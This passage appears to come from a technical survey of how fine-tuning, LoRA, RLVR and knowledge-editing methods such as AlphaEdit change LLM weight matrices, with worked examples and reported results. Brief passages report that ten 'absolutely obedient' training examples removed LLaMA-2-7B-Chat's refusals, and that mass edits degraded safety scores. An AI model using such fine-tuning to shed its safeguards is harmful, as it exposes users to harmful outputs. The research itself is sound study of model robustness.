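A model can have such weights and still tolerate random noise, because the noise changes each weight only slightly. Suppose a matrix with 58.7 million entries, the size of a feedforward matrix in Llama 3.1-8B, contains a critical weight of 1, while the others have a standard deviation of 0.014. Setting the critical weight to zero is a change of length 1. Random noise of the same total length would have $\sigma = 1/7{,}663 \approx 0.00013$, and would change the critical weight by about 0.01% and a typical weight by about 1%. Even noise with the same standard deviation as the other weights would change the critical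 one by only about 1.4%.

A model can therefore be almost unaffected by noise in a matrix and still depend completely on one of its entries. Noise experiments cannot detect this dependence, so tolerance to noise does not show that the matrix is safe to edit freely.

Aizpurua and colleagues suggest that a critical weight matters because it is the most extreme in its matrix, not because of its exact value. Their grouping tends to place extreme weights in small groups of their own, so they remain extreme when the groups are given new values in the same order. This idea fits a related test, in which moving weights to a group with a neighbouring value left Llama's perplexity at 9.08, while moving the same number to groups with very different values raised it to 28.14. But the second change also changed the weights' values much more, and the test did not isolate any critical weight.

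The shuffling experiment moved nearly every weight in Llama's layer-10 gate-projection matrix to a new position, and perplexity rose by only 8%, so that matrix contains no single weight that the model cannot do without. The collapse after random replacement in layer 1 might come from losing such a weight or from the coordinated shift of millions of ordinary ones. Repeating the replacement while leaving the few most extreme weights untouched would distinguish these explanations.

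## Where fine-tuning writes its changes

Random noise is equally strong in every direction of a weight matrix, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights in directions that reduce the loss on a particular task. If the weak components of a matrix were unused, a developer could add new skills there without disturbing existing ones.

### Small updates with large effects

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a pretrained matrix $W_0$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. It trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, and adds their product:

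$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the scale of the update. $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. Training adjusts $r(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$. For a 14,336 by 4,096 up-projection and $r=16$, that is 294,912 numbers instead of 58.7 million, or 0.5% as many. *LoRA* (2021) reports that the method can cut the number of trainable parameters in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000.

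Comparing two changes to this up-projection, each with a Frobenius norm of 5, shows why such a small update can matter. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.014, the matrix has a norm of about 107, so each change is less than 5% of it. One change is isotropic noise, and the other is a rank-one update $5uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors in random directions. Both typically have a cosine of about 0.00013 with the original weights.

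For any input of length 1, the noise moves the output by about 0.078. The update moves it by 5, 64 times as far, if the input lies along $v$, and not at all if the input is orthogonal to $v$. The update moves the output only along $u$, where the noise contributes about 0.00065. If later layers respond to $u$ alone, the update has more than 7,000 times the effect of the noise for an input along $v$, although both are equally close to orthogonal to the weights.

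Averaged over random inputs, the two changes disturb the output equally. The update has a larger effect only if real inputs have a sizeable component along $v$, which training tends to ensure. In full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, each gradient step is a sum of products $\delta x^\top$, so its input directions come from the training text. LoRA's first step is $-\eta(\alpha/r)^2\,GA_0^\top A_0$, where $G$ is the gradient, $\eta$ the learning rate and $A_0$ the random starting value of $A$. The input directions of this first step are random because $A_0$ is, but its output directions already reduce the loss. Later steps also adjust $A$.

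### New dominant directions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues compared the singular vectors of matrices before and after training. In matrices tuned with LoRA, they found strong components whose singular vectors had low cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix. They call these "intruder dimensions". Full fine-tuning produced almost none among the ten strongest components of each matrix.

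An intruder dimension can be nearly orthogonal to each of the old directions and still overlap with the space they use. The input directions of a full-rank up-projection span the entire input space, so any new input direction overlaps with some of them. Each overlap can be small. For example, in 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over 4,096 orthogonal directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

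To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest one in each matrix and multiplied its singular value by a factor $\lambda$ below 1. They measured forgetting by the rise in loss on text like the original training data. These are some of their results for LLaMA2-7B, relative to the tuned model:

| Fine-tuning data | LoRA rank | $\lambda$ | Change in task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
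|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Mathematics | 16 | 0.7 | −2.7% | −28.2% |
| Code | 16 | 0.5 | −0.6% | −24.4% |
| Code | 64 | 0.3 | −5.0% | −12.7% |

Shrinking original components of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the benefit was specific to the intruders. However, the rank-16 mathematics model also lost a good deal of accuracy at $\lambda=0.3$, which suggests that its intruders carried part of what it had learned. Intruders are only one cause of forgetting. After training on a single task, full fine-tuning usually caused more forgetting than LoRA, even though it produced almost no intruders. But when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, the LoRA models accumulated intruders and lost earlier skills faster than with full fine-tuning.

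*VeFA* (2025) points out that reordering a layer's hidden units, with matching changes to the adjacent matrices, alters the singular vectors but leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The cosine test in the definition can therefore detect a difference that has no effect. This is a fair objection to the cosine as a measure of functional change, but it does not explain the results of the experiment with $\lambda$, which changed the model's losses.

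Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate how strong an update must be to create an intruder. They assume that its directions are random relative to the original matrix. For a matrix with $p$ singular values $s_i$ and aspect ratio $c = p/\max(m,n)$, the critical strength is

$$\bar\theta = \Bigl[\varphi(z)\Bigl(c\,\varphi(z)+\frac{1-c}{z}\Bigr)\Bigr]^{-1/2}, \qquad \varphi(z)=\frac1p\sum_i\frac{z}{z^2-s_i^2},$$

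where $z$ lies slightly above the largest singular value. For a matrix of pure noise, this reduces to $\sigma(mn)^{1/4}$, the strength at which a learned component first stands out from noise.

Across 18 LoRA adapters on seven models, the formula predicted the measured threshold to within a factor of two for 82% of matrices. Assigning every matrix the median measured threshold of its adapter would have scored 83%, but the formula needs only the original weights. It also distinguished fairly well between matrices with and without intruders.

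The calculation helps explain why full fine-tuning creates so few intruders. In the small networks Balzano and colleagues examined, training from scratch substantially changed only a small share of the singular values. When Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the updates spread over roughly 385 and 345 directions, respectively, and their strongest new components reached less than 1% of the critical strength.

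Isotropic noise is even more diffuse. At a Frobenius norm of 5, its strongest component in the up-projection has a strength of about 0.12, while the rank-one update puts all 5 into one component. Xie and Alanwar tested an artificial update on about 24 matrices from Qwen. When they spread it over 16 random directions instead of one, its norm had to be three times as large before an intruder appeared.

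They also compared the damage from updates of equal norm. In a Mistral model with a rank-256 adapter scaled to twice its trained strength, applying the update only to matrices where it exceeded the predicted threshold raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340. Applying an update of the same total norm only to the other matrices raised it to 39. Mistral is an extreme case, since the same comparison in Qwen and Llama showed only about a 1.5-fold difference. Limiting each matrix according to its threshold reduced Mistral's rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77, but the simpler remedy of halving the learning rate reduced it to 1.12.

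### Starting from the top or the bottom

Two methods start LoRA from components of the original matrix instead of random values. *PiSSA* (2024) puts the top $r$ components into the trainable part and freezes the rest. *MiLoRA* (2024) instead trains the bottom components and freezes the top ones, in the hope of preserving pretrained knowledge. In both, the frozen and trainable parts initially add up to the original matrix.

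Starting in the weak directions does not keep the update there. Small changes $\delta B$ and $\delta A$ to the two factors change their product by about

$$(\delta B)A + B(\delta A).$$

The first term keeps the input directions of the chosen components but can map them to any output, while the second keeps their output directions but can take any input. Training the bottom components can therefore connect a weak input direction to the strongest output direction. Strong components also have larger factors, so the same change in $A$ and $B$ alters the matrix more. At an equal learning rate, PiSSA effectively takes larger steps than MiLoRA, so comparing them is partly a comparison of step sizes.

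Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026), in *Least but not Last*, compared both methods with training components from the middle of the spectrum. They first fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on other image datasets. On one of these, Caltech-101, accuracy was nearly the same whichever components they trained. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 7.2 percentage points when they trained the top components, 5.8 when they trained the bottom ones, and 3.4 to 4.0 when they started from three points in between. Deleting single components had suggested that damage should decrease steadily towards the bottom, but training the bottom components also changed the strongest ones, as the product formula allows.

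They then repeated the comparison on LLaMA-2 7B, using each method's original training settings and a version of PiSSA's settings with a higher learning rate. Here forgetting measures how poorly the tuned model predicts the tokens that the original would have chosen. The table shows averages over four runs:

| Components trained | Settings | Maths accuracy | Maths forgetting | Python accuracy | Python forgetting |
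|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top (PiSSA) | PiSSA's | 39.5% | 3.26 | 34.3% | 3.19 |
| Top (PiSSA) | high rate | 21.3% | 7.23 | 37.9% | 4.71 |
| Middle | high rate | 42.5% | 3.64 | 42.4% | 3.70 |
| Bottom (MiLoRA) | high rate | 32.0% | 5.00 | 29.7% | 5.25 |
| Bottom (MiLoRA) | MiLoRA's | 40.2% | 4.27 | 39.4% | 3.59 |

When each method used its own settings, MiLoRA caused more forgetting than PiSSA, although it was designed to cause less. The gap was much larger on common-sense questions, where forgetting was 10.7 for MiLoRA and 3.2 for PiSSA. The settings differ in more than the choice of components, so the weak directions may not explain the gap.

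Quercia and colleagues conclude that both ends of the spectrum are more vulnerable than the middle. For the bottom components of LLaMA-2, most of the evidence comes from failed runs. MiLoRA's maths accuracy at the high learning rate has a standard deviation of 21.4 points, which is what one run near zero and three near 42.7% would give. The spread in forgetting fits the same pattern, with forgetting of about 3.6 in the three successful runs, close to the value for the middle components. Updating the bottom components seems less stable at high learning rates, but when training succeeded, it worked about as well as updating the middle ones. The top components did worse even on Python, where no run seems to have failed.

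### Lost performance, intact knowledge

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that a model can lose a skill without losing the knowledge behind it, because fine-tuning shifts its internal features almost at right angles to their main direction.

Researchers pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 fictional people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, first-token accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To check whether the facts were gone, they briefly retrained saved copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the final one. Since the two halves did not overlap, the model must have retained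 the facts.

A similar reversal occurred in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Training it on ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient assistant reduced its safety score, the share of harmful requests it resisted, from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%.

The experiments support the distinction between performance and knowledge better than they support the explanation by orthogonality. In the theoretical analysis, Zheng and colleagues assume that each update satisfies

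$$W^\top \Delta W = 0,$$

which means that the update's outputs are orthogonal to every output the original matrix can produce. Their theory uses square matrices. If such a matrix has full rank, as learned matrices almost always do, the only update that satisfies the equation is zero. The assumption therefore already requires a low-rank matrix, or at best holds approximately for updates that write to weak output directions.

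Their measurements do not test this assumption directly, because the angles they report are between updates from different stages of training, not between updates and weights. They also measured how far the main direction of the features moved. It moved clearly in three of the four periods they examined. In the fourth, from the start to the end of the second task, it hardly moved overall because earlier and later shifts cancelled. Even if the orthogonality argument is right, an update that leaves the main directions intact can still reduce accuracy by 90 points. The intact knowledge makes the loss easier to repair, but users would see wrong answers until someone repaired it.

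### Reinforcement learning away from the strong components

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLVR mostly avoids the strong components of the weight matrices, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, targets them.

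In Qwen3-8B, the subspaces spanned by the strongest components rotated much less under RLVR than under supervised fine-tuning, and the singular values hardly changed. Models trained with human preferences or for multi-step tasks with tools showed the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own outputs, so each step changes its predictions only slightly, and the structure of the pretrained weights steers the step away from directions that would change them sharply.

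Some of this could reflect the size of the updates alone, since a smaller update would also rotate the strong subspaces less. The proof does not settle the matter. It uses a classical bound, in which the rotation of the top $k$ directions is at most

$$\sin\Theta \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{s_k-s_{k+1}}.$$

The bound depends on the size of the update but not its direction, and it is weak when the gap between neighbouring singular values is small. Xie and Alanwar found the gaps too small for a bound of this kind to be useful in all 9,840 of their LoRA measurements.

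Zhu and colleagues also looked at which individual weights changed. They define "principal weights" as the largest entries of a low-rank approximation of the matrix, and RLVR changed these less often than expected by chance. Rounding exaggerates this pattern, because principal weights tend to be large and bfloat16 stores large weights less precisely, so they seem unchanged more often. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that rounding cannot create the pattern alone, since different training runs from the same model changed many of the same weights. In the up-projection of one middle block, the overlap between runs averaged 0.58, compared with 0.44 expected by chance.

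An intervention on a 1.5-billion-parameter model gives stronger support. Training only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, closely reproduced ordinary RLVR, while training only the principal half made the slowest progress. PiSSA, which trains the top components, gave no clear gain over LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates. The collapse may not be specific to reinforcement learning, because PiSSA and MiLoRA were also unstable at high learning rates in the supervised experiments on LLaMA-2.

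*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that most of RLVR's reasoning gain comes from the strongest component of the weight update $\Delta W$, even though this component does not contain most of the update's energy. *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that RLVR gradients concentrate in their own leading components, unlike gradients from supervised fine-tuning or random rewards. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) suggests that the updates stay low-rank because reinforcement learning favours solutions whose predictions remain close to the original model's.

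These findings are compatible with *The Path Not Taken*, because an update can consist mainly of one component of its own and still lie among the weak components of the matrix it changes. If both descriptions are right, a single direction that looks unimportant in the pretrained matrix can account for much of a model's improvement in reasoning.

### Noise in the weak directions of a fine-tuned model

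Shielding the top components from GaussMark's noise protects some fine-tuned models better than others, depending on how they were trained. LoRA's intruder dimensions often rank among the strongest components, so a provider who computes the SVD after fine-tuning would shield many of them, while one who reuses the base model's SVD would not. Supervised fine-tuning of all weights changes the strong components considerably, and shielding them would protect that part of the change. Much of the change from RLVR seems to lie outside the strong components, so it would still be exposed to the noise.

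Staats and colleagues' BERT experiment deleted the components that may have stored an update, whereas adding noise leaves the update in place. Most fine-tuned skills may survive noise that is small and random, but weak directions do not themselves protect those skills.

Shielding can even increase the risk to what fine-tuning stored in the weak components. One of the Phi-3.5-Mini trials shielded 1,024 components. If 58% of the noise energy remains, a provider would have to multiply the variance by about 1.7 to keep the total noise the same. The expected damage through the unshielded directions would then rise by the same factor, according to the trace formula.

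Perplexity on web text could miss this damage, since fine-tuning often teaches behaviour that such text rarely tests. It would be better to add the same shielded noise to a base model and its fine-tuned version, then measure the skills that fine-tuning added. For a chat model, these should include refusing harmful requests. Training on ten examples was enough to remove this behaviour from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

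## Knowledge edits that avoid the directions in use

Knowledge editing is more selective than fine-tuning, which follows the gradient of a loss. An edit changes a few matrices to correct the model's answer to one question, while trying to leave its other answers alone. Recent methods protect those other answers by making the change orthogonal to the inputs that a matrix receives on other text. The angle between the change and the weights does not matter.

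### Rewriting one fact

Most of these methods edit the down-projection $W$ in one or more feedforward layers. They treat it as a memory that returns a value for every key. Here the key $k$ is the widened vector that reaches the matrix, and the value is the output $Wk$. (In the reading of Geva and colleagues, the keys were the rows of the up-projection.)

ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, rewrites a single fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands:

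1. Run the model on text about the subject and record the key $k$ at the subject's last token.
2. Search by gradient descent for a value $v$ that would make the model give the new answer.
3. Change $W$ so that it maps $k$ to $v$.

Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit by causal tracing, which measures how strongly the recall of a fact depends on each part of the network. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* that the layer where a method writes a fact need not be the one that stores it.

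Let $r = v - Wk$ be the difference between the wanted output and the current one. Infinitely many matrices $\Delta$ satisfy $\Delta k = r$. ROME uses the one that disturbs the outputs for other keys least on average:

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1}k},$$

where $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over a large body of text. The inverse $C^{-1}$ is large in directions that keys rarely use, so ROME already favours those directions.

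MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published a year later, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys of the new facts, the columns of $R$ the wanted changes, and the columns of $K_0$ the keys of knowledge to preserve. MEMIT minimises

$$\|\Delta K_1 - R\|_F^2 + \lambda\,\|\Delta K_0\|_F^2,$$

and the solution is

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top\bigl(\lambda K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top\bigr)^{-1}.$$

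The first term is the error on the new facts, and the second is the disturbance to the old ones. With a larger $\lambda$, the edit preserves old facts better but writes new ones less accurately.

### Projecting onto unused directions

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid this trade-off by allowing only changes that have no effect on preserved keys. They build $K_0$ from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia and form the square matrix $K_0K_0^\top$. If $u$ is an eigenvector of length 1, its eigenvalue is

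$$\sum_j (u\cdot k_j)^2,$$

with one term for every preserved key. An eigenvalue of zero means that no preserved key has any component along $u$. The eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues span the null space. Collect them as the columns of $\hat U$ and define

$$P = \hat U\hat U^\top.$$

Multiplying a vector by $P$ keeps the part that lies in unused directions and removes the rest, so $PK_0 = 0$. Any update of the form $\Delta P$ then satisfies

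$$(W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

Every preserved output stays exactly the same, however large $\Delta$ is. The condition restricts only the input side of the update, so the update can still write to any output direction.

It remains to find the update that writes the new facts. Fang and colleagues minimise

$$\|\Delta P K_1 - R\|_F^2 + \|\Delta P\|_F^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|_F^2,$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of facts edited earlier. The second term keeps the update small, and the third protects the earlier edits. The solution is

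$$\Delta P = R K_1^\top P\bigl(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\bigr)^{-1}.$$

For a single fact with no earlier edits, this simplifies to

$$\Delta P = \frac{r\,k^\top P}{1+k^\top P k}.$$

The penalty on the size of the update adds the 1 in the denominator, so the output for $k$ moves by only a fraction $k^\top Pk/(1+k^\top Pk)$ of the intended change. The edit therefore works well only if a large part of the new key lies in unused directions.

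### A case in three dimensions

Suppose that keys have three entries and values have two, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The preserved keys are $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$, with outputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Summing their products gives

$$K_0K_0^\top = \begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalues of about 2.62, 0.38 and 0. The eigenvector for zero is $(0,0,1)$, so $P$ keeps the third entry of a vector and sets the other two to zero.

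The new fact has the key $k=(1,0,2)$. Its output is now $(1,6)$ and should become $(1,11)$, so $r=(0,5)$. Leaving out the size penalty for simplicity, the projected update is

$$\Delta P = \frac{r\,k^\top P}{k^\top Pk} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&2.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrix maps $k$ to $(1,\,1\cdot 0+5.5\cdot 2) = (1,11)$ and leaves both preserved outputs unchanged. With the size penalty, the edit would achieve four fifths of the change.

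Without projection, the smallest update that writes the new fact has second row $(1,0,2)$ and zeros in the first. Its norm is 2.24, compared with 2.5 for the projected update, but it adds 1 to the second entry of both preserved outputs. Avoiding the directions in use therefore requires a somewhat larger change to the weights.

The projected update does not harm the preserved outputs, even though it is far from orthogonal to $W$. The cosine between the update and $W$ is 0.90, an angle of about 25 degrees. By the GaussMark argument, an update this far from orthogonal should be dangerous.

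### Random noise of the same size

Random noise is not constrained in this way. Noise with the same norm of 2.5, spread over the six entries of the small matrix, typically moves the output for the preserved key $(1,0,0)$ by 1.4, and that output has a length of 1.

Noise of a given norm changes the output for any one key less when the matrix is large. In Llama 3 8B's down-projection, which has 14,336 inputs, noise with a Frobenius norm of 1 changes the output for every key of length 1 by about 0.008. A rank-one update of the same norm, as in LoRA, changes the output far more for keys along its input direction, and projection also prevents it from changing any preserved output.

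Projecting a random matrix $E$ in the same way would give a perturbation $EP$ that leaves all preserved outputs unchanged. It therefore could not watermark text whose keys all lie among the preserved ones.

### Two thousand edits

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on three models, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table gives their results on CounterFact, where the edits replace true facts with false ones. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old. Generalisation is the same measure for reworded questions. Specificity is the share of questions about related subjects for which the correct answer remains more probable than the edit's new answer.

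| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 8B | unedited | 7.85% | 10.58% | 89.48% |
| LLaMA3 8B | MEMIT | 65.65% | 64.65% | 51.56% |
| LLaMA3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.90% | 94.22% | 67.88% |
| GPT-J 6B | unedited | 16.22% | 18.56% | 83.11% |
| GPT-J 6B | MEMIT | 98.55% | 95.50% | 63.64% |
| GPT-J 6B | AlphaEdit | 99.75% | 96.38% | 75.48% |
| GPT2-XL 1.5B | unedited | 22.23% | 24.34% | 78.53% |
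| GPT2-XL 1.5B | MEMIT | 94.70% | 85.82% | 60.50% |
| GPT2-XL 1.5B | AlphaEdit | 99.50% | 93.95% | 66.39% |

Each test compares only two answers, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would score around 50%. MEMIT's specificity on LLaMA3 is close to that. AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT on every measure in the table, most clearly on LLaMA3. The gap was smaller on GPT-J, where MEMIT already wrote nearly all the new facts.

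AlphaEdit also kept LLaMA3's scores on six general language tasks near their original level for 3,000 edits, while the scores with competing methods fell towards zero after 2,000. But LLaMA3's specificity after editing with AlphaEdit was 21.6 points lower than the unedited model's. The guarantee covers only keys in the Wikipedia sample, and questions about related subjects can have keys that resemble the edited ones.

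Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the published code and confirmed all three scores, obtaining 99.25%, 93.40% and 68.96% for LLaMA3. They could not reproduce the results for fluency and consistency, two measures of the text that an edited model writes. The edited LLaMA3 scored 3.4 on consistency, while Fang and colleagues report 32.4. The unedited model also scored 3.6 instead of 24.1, so much of the discrepancy is unrelated to editing.

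Suresh and Hariharan suspected a fault in the code that generates text in batches. Replacing that code brought the unedited models closer to the published scores, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text. They could not tell whether the editing or some remaining fault was responsible. An efficacy of 99% therefore does not show that the model can still write normally.

On newer models, AlphaEdit reached an efficacy of 99.8% with Qwen2.5-3B, but only 48.9% with Phi-3 and 45.3% with Gemma-2. Phi-3 scored 46.4% before any edit, while the other unedited models scored between 8% and 22%, so the test itself may have failed, and the Phi-3 result is weak evidence about projection. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feedforward layer before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan think this may distort the edit.

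### Leakage

AlphaEdit's guarantee requires eigenvalues of exactly zero, which are rare in real data. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) note in *BetaEdit* that $K_0K_0^\top$ typically has full rank, so its true null space contains only the zero vector. Fang and colleagues therefore treat all eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero.

Adding a third preserved key, $(0,1,0.1)$, to the small example makes the keys span the whole space. The smallest eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^\top$ is then about 0.0033, which is below the cutoff, so the method still treats the corresponding eigenvector, roughly $(0.03,\,-0.07,\,1)$, as unused. Writing the same new fact along this direction moves each of the three preserved outputs by about 0.08, which is small compared with the intended change of 5. But a hundred similar edits that shift the outputs in the same direction would move them by about 8.

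Liu and colleagues measured this leakage as

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|_F,$$

where $V_0$ holds the original outputs and $\Delta$ is the sum of all edits so far. Over 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage grew steadily and often exceeded MEMIT's. The formulas suggest why. MEMIT penalises a change along each direction in proportion to how much the preserved keys use it, however little that is. AlphaEdit makes no distinction among directions below its cutoff.

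A separate problem is that this measure of leakage can't detect effects on facts outside the sample. If one fact in a million depends on a certain direction, a random sample of 100,000 facts has about a 90% chance of including no such fact. The direction will then look free, but an edit that uses it will disturb the facts that depend on it.

These weaknesses matter more as edits accumulate. Liu and colleagues made edits one at a time and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top prediction, a stricter test than Fang and colleagues used. Both AlphaEdit and MEMIT also protected earlier edits in this comparison. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit's efficacy in LLaMA3 fell from 97.3% after 300 edits to zero after 5,000. MEMIT's was still 87.1% after 5,000 edits but had fallen to zero by 10,000. In GPT-J, AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT, with an efficacy of 82.6% after 10,000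 edits compared with 27.2%.

Suresh and Hariharan kept the easier test and batches of 100. At 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 49% in all four of their models, about what guessing would give. At 10,000 edits, it had risen to 69.4% in LLaMA3 and 97.8% in GPT-J. The recovery in GPT-J is hard to believe if both figures come from one continuous run. To reach 97.8% overall, the model would need to get at least 95.7% of the first 5,000 edits right at the end, so later edits to other facts would have had to fix most of the earlier failures. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation.

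The figure for LLaMA3 at 10,000 edits is better supported, because Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar one, 66.8%, in *EvoEdit*. Editing also weakened general abilities. Suresh and Hariharan found that LLaMA3's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones, fell sharply after about 5,000 edits.

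### Projection, penalty or cutoff

AlphaEdit's good results at 1,000 or 2,000 edits may not come from the projection, because the method also penalises large updates and changes to earlier edits. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the projection and the penalties separately in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

They first found that the projector is almost equal to the identity matrix, because only a few dozen eigenvalues exceed the cutoff. If it removes 36 of 14,336 directions, for example, its diagonal entries average 0.997. The projector could still matter, because the inputs to feedforward matrices can be strongly low-dimensional, and those few dozen directions might contain most of a typical key's length.

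A direct comparison by Yang and colleagues is more convincing. When they switched off the projector but kept the size penalty, efficacy, generalisation and specificity hardly changed for most of the range of penalties they tried. They conclude that the penalty accounts for most of the preservation.

A wide range of penalty strengths works about equally well. Lowering the penalty from 1 to 0.001 changed the average of the three scores only from 87.7% to 88.5%. At 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude and editing performance collapsed. The penalty seems to act as a safeguard against updates that grow too large.

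Their other results are consistent with a small benefit from projection. With a penalty of 0.001, AlphaEdit had a specificity of 75.0%, compared with 72.2% for an equal penalty on every weight without a projector. If the projector was the only difference between the two runs, it raised specificity by almost three points, considerably more than the variation between repeated runs.

Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of protecting earlier edits, which Yang and colleagues did not do. After 2,000 single edits to LLaMA3, efficacy was 95.6% with this protection and zero without it. Liu and colleagues also tried doubling MEMIT's general penalty and, separately, replacing the keys of earlier edits with random ones. Both changes somewhat restrained the total change to the weights but made the edits less successful. Keeping updates small is therefore only part of the explanation, and protecting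 the particular directions that earlier edits have used also helps.

A lower cutoff strengthens the projection because it treats more directions as in use. When Yang and colleagues lowered it, specificity improved, but efficacy and generalisation fell sharply. The removed directions evidently contained information needed for the new facts.

The paper's own method, FisherEdit, drops the projector and penalises changes to each weight in proportion to that weight's estimated Fisher information. It estimates this information once, from the squared gradients on 1,000 MMLU questions. After 1,000 edits, FisherEdit's average score was 88.8%, compared with 87.7% for AlphaEdit. The gains were 2.4 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.4 in Olmo-3-7B.

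Estimated sensitivity is also uneven across weights. In the down-projection of layer 4, the most sensitive 1% of weights account for 17% of the total in Llama and 53% in Qwen. Replacing these top values with the median lowered Llama's specificity by 1.7 points.

### Keys that overlap

Making an edit while preserving existing outputs is hardest when the new key lies almost entirely in directions already in use. In the original three-dimensional example, suppose the new key is $(2,0,0.1)$ and the wanted change is still $(0,5)$. Projection removes everything except the last entry, 0.1. To achieve the full change, the update needs an entry of 50 instead of 2.5. That update would also move the output for a later key such as $(0,0,1)$ by 50. With AlphaEdit's size penalty, the update stays small but achieves only 1% of the change.

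Two facts with the same key pose a harder problem, because a matrix always gives the same output for the same input. Editing methods usually take the key from the last token of the subject, which differs between facts in the standard benchmarks. Liu and colleagues instead took it from the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is". Efficacy on LLaMA3 was then 54.7% after 300 edits, compared with 96.8% for subject tokens, and fell to zero after 2,000. They expect a similar problem when several edits concern the same subject.

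Too little overlap also limits editing. A correction should apply to other wordings of the question, and it can reach them only if their keys resemble the edited one. In the simplified formula for a single edit, another key $k'$ receives

$$\frac{k^\top P k'}{k^\top P k}$$

times the change that $k$ receives. Verma and colleagues measured the corresponding ratio for edits made in English and tested in other languages in Llama-3.1-8B. For German it peaked at about 0.4, near layer 12. For Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 in every layer, so less than a tenth of the edit reached those keys.

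AlphaEdit's efficacy followed a similar pattern. On CounterFact it was 97.0% in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu. Efficacy in German was high despite the low ratio, probably because the test requires only that the new answer become more probable than the old one.

Better-aligned keys would not fully solve this. Verma and colleagues found that the output change needed in the other language was largely orthogonal to the one needed in English, so even an edit that took full effect there would change the output largely in the wrong direction. When they trained the model to align its representations across languages, edits acted more strongly on keys in other languages, but transfer improved only partly and performance on other tasks fell somewhat.

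An editor therefore needs the new key to overlap with rephrasings of the same question and with little else. The model's earlier training largely determines whether it does.

### Updating the projector

EvoEdit and BetaEdit both extend the protected space as edits accumulate. In EvoEdit, each batch of edits removes some directions from the projector. Let $Q$ be an orthonormal basis for the parts of the newly edited keys that lie in the free space, $PK_1$. The next projector is

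$$P_{\text{new}} = P - QQ^\top.$$

Later edits do not change the outputs for these keys, except for small components that the method discards for numerical stability. Lyu and colleagues tested how well early edits lasted in LLaMA3 as they added facts one at a time. Between the 100th and the 2,000th edit, accuracy on the first 100 facts fell by 53% with AlphaEdit and by 2% with EvoEdit. On reworded questions, it fell by 34% with AlphaEdit and by 7% with EvoEdit.

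BetaEdit recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits to include the keys of earlier edits. It also restores MEMIT's penalty on changes to preserved outputs, to limit leakage through the approximate null space. The table compares both methods with AlphaEdit after 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3 8B. Scores are not comparable between the two halves of the table because the tests and batch sizes differ.

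| Test | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More probable of two answers, batches of 100 | AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 58.3% | 51.8% |
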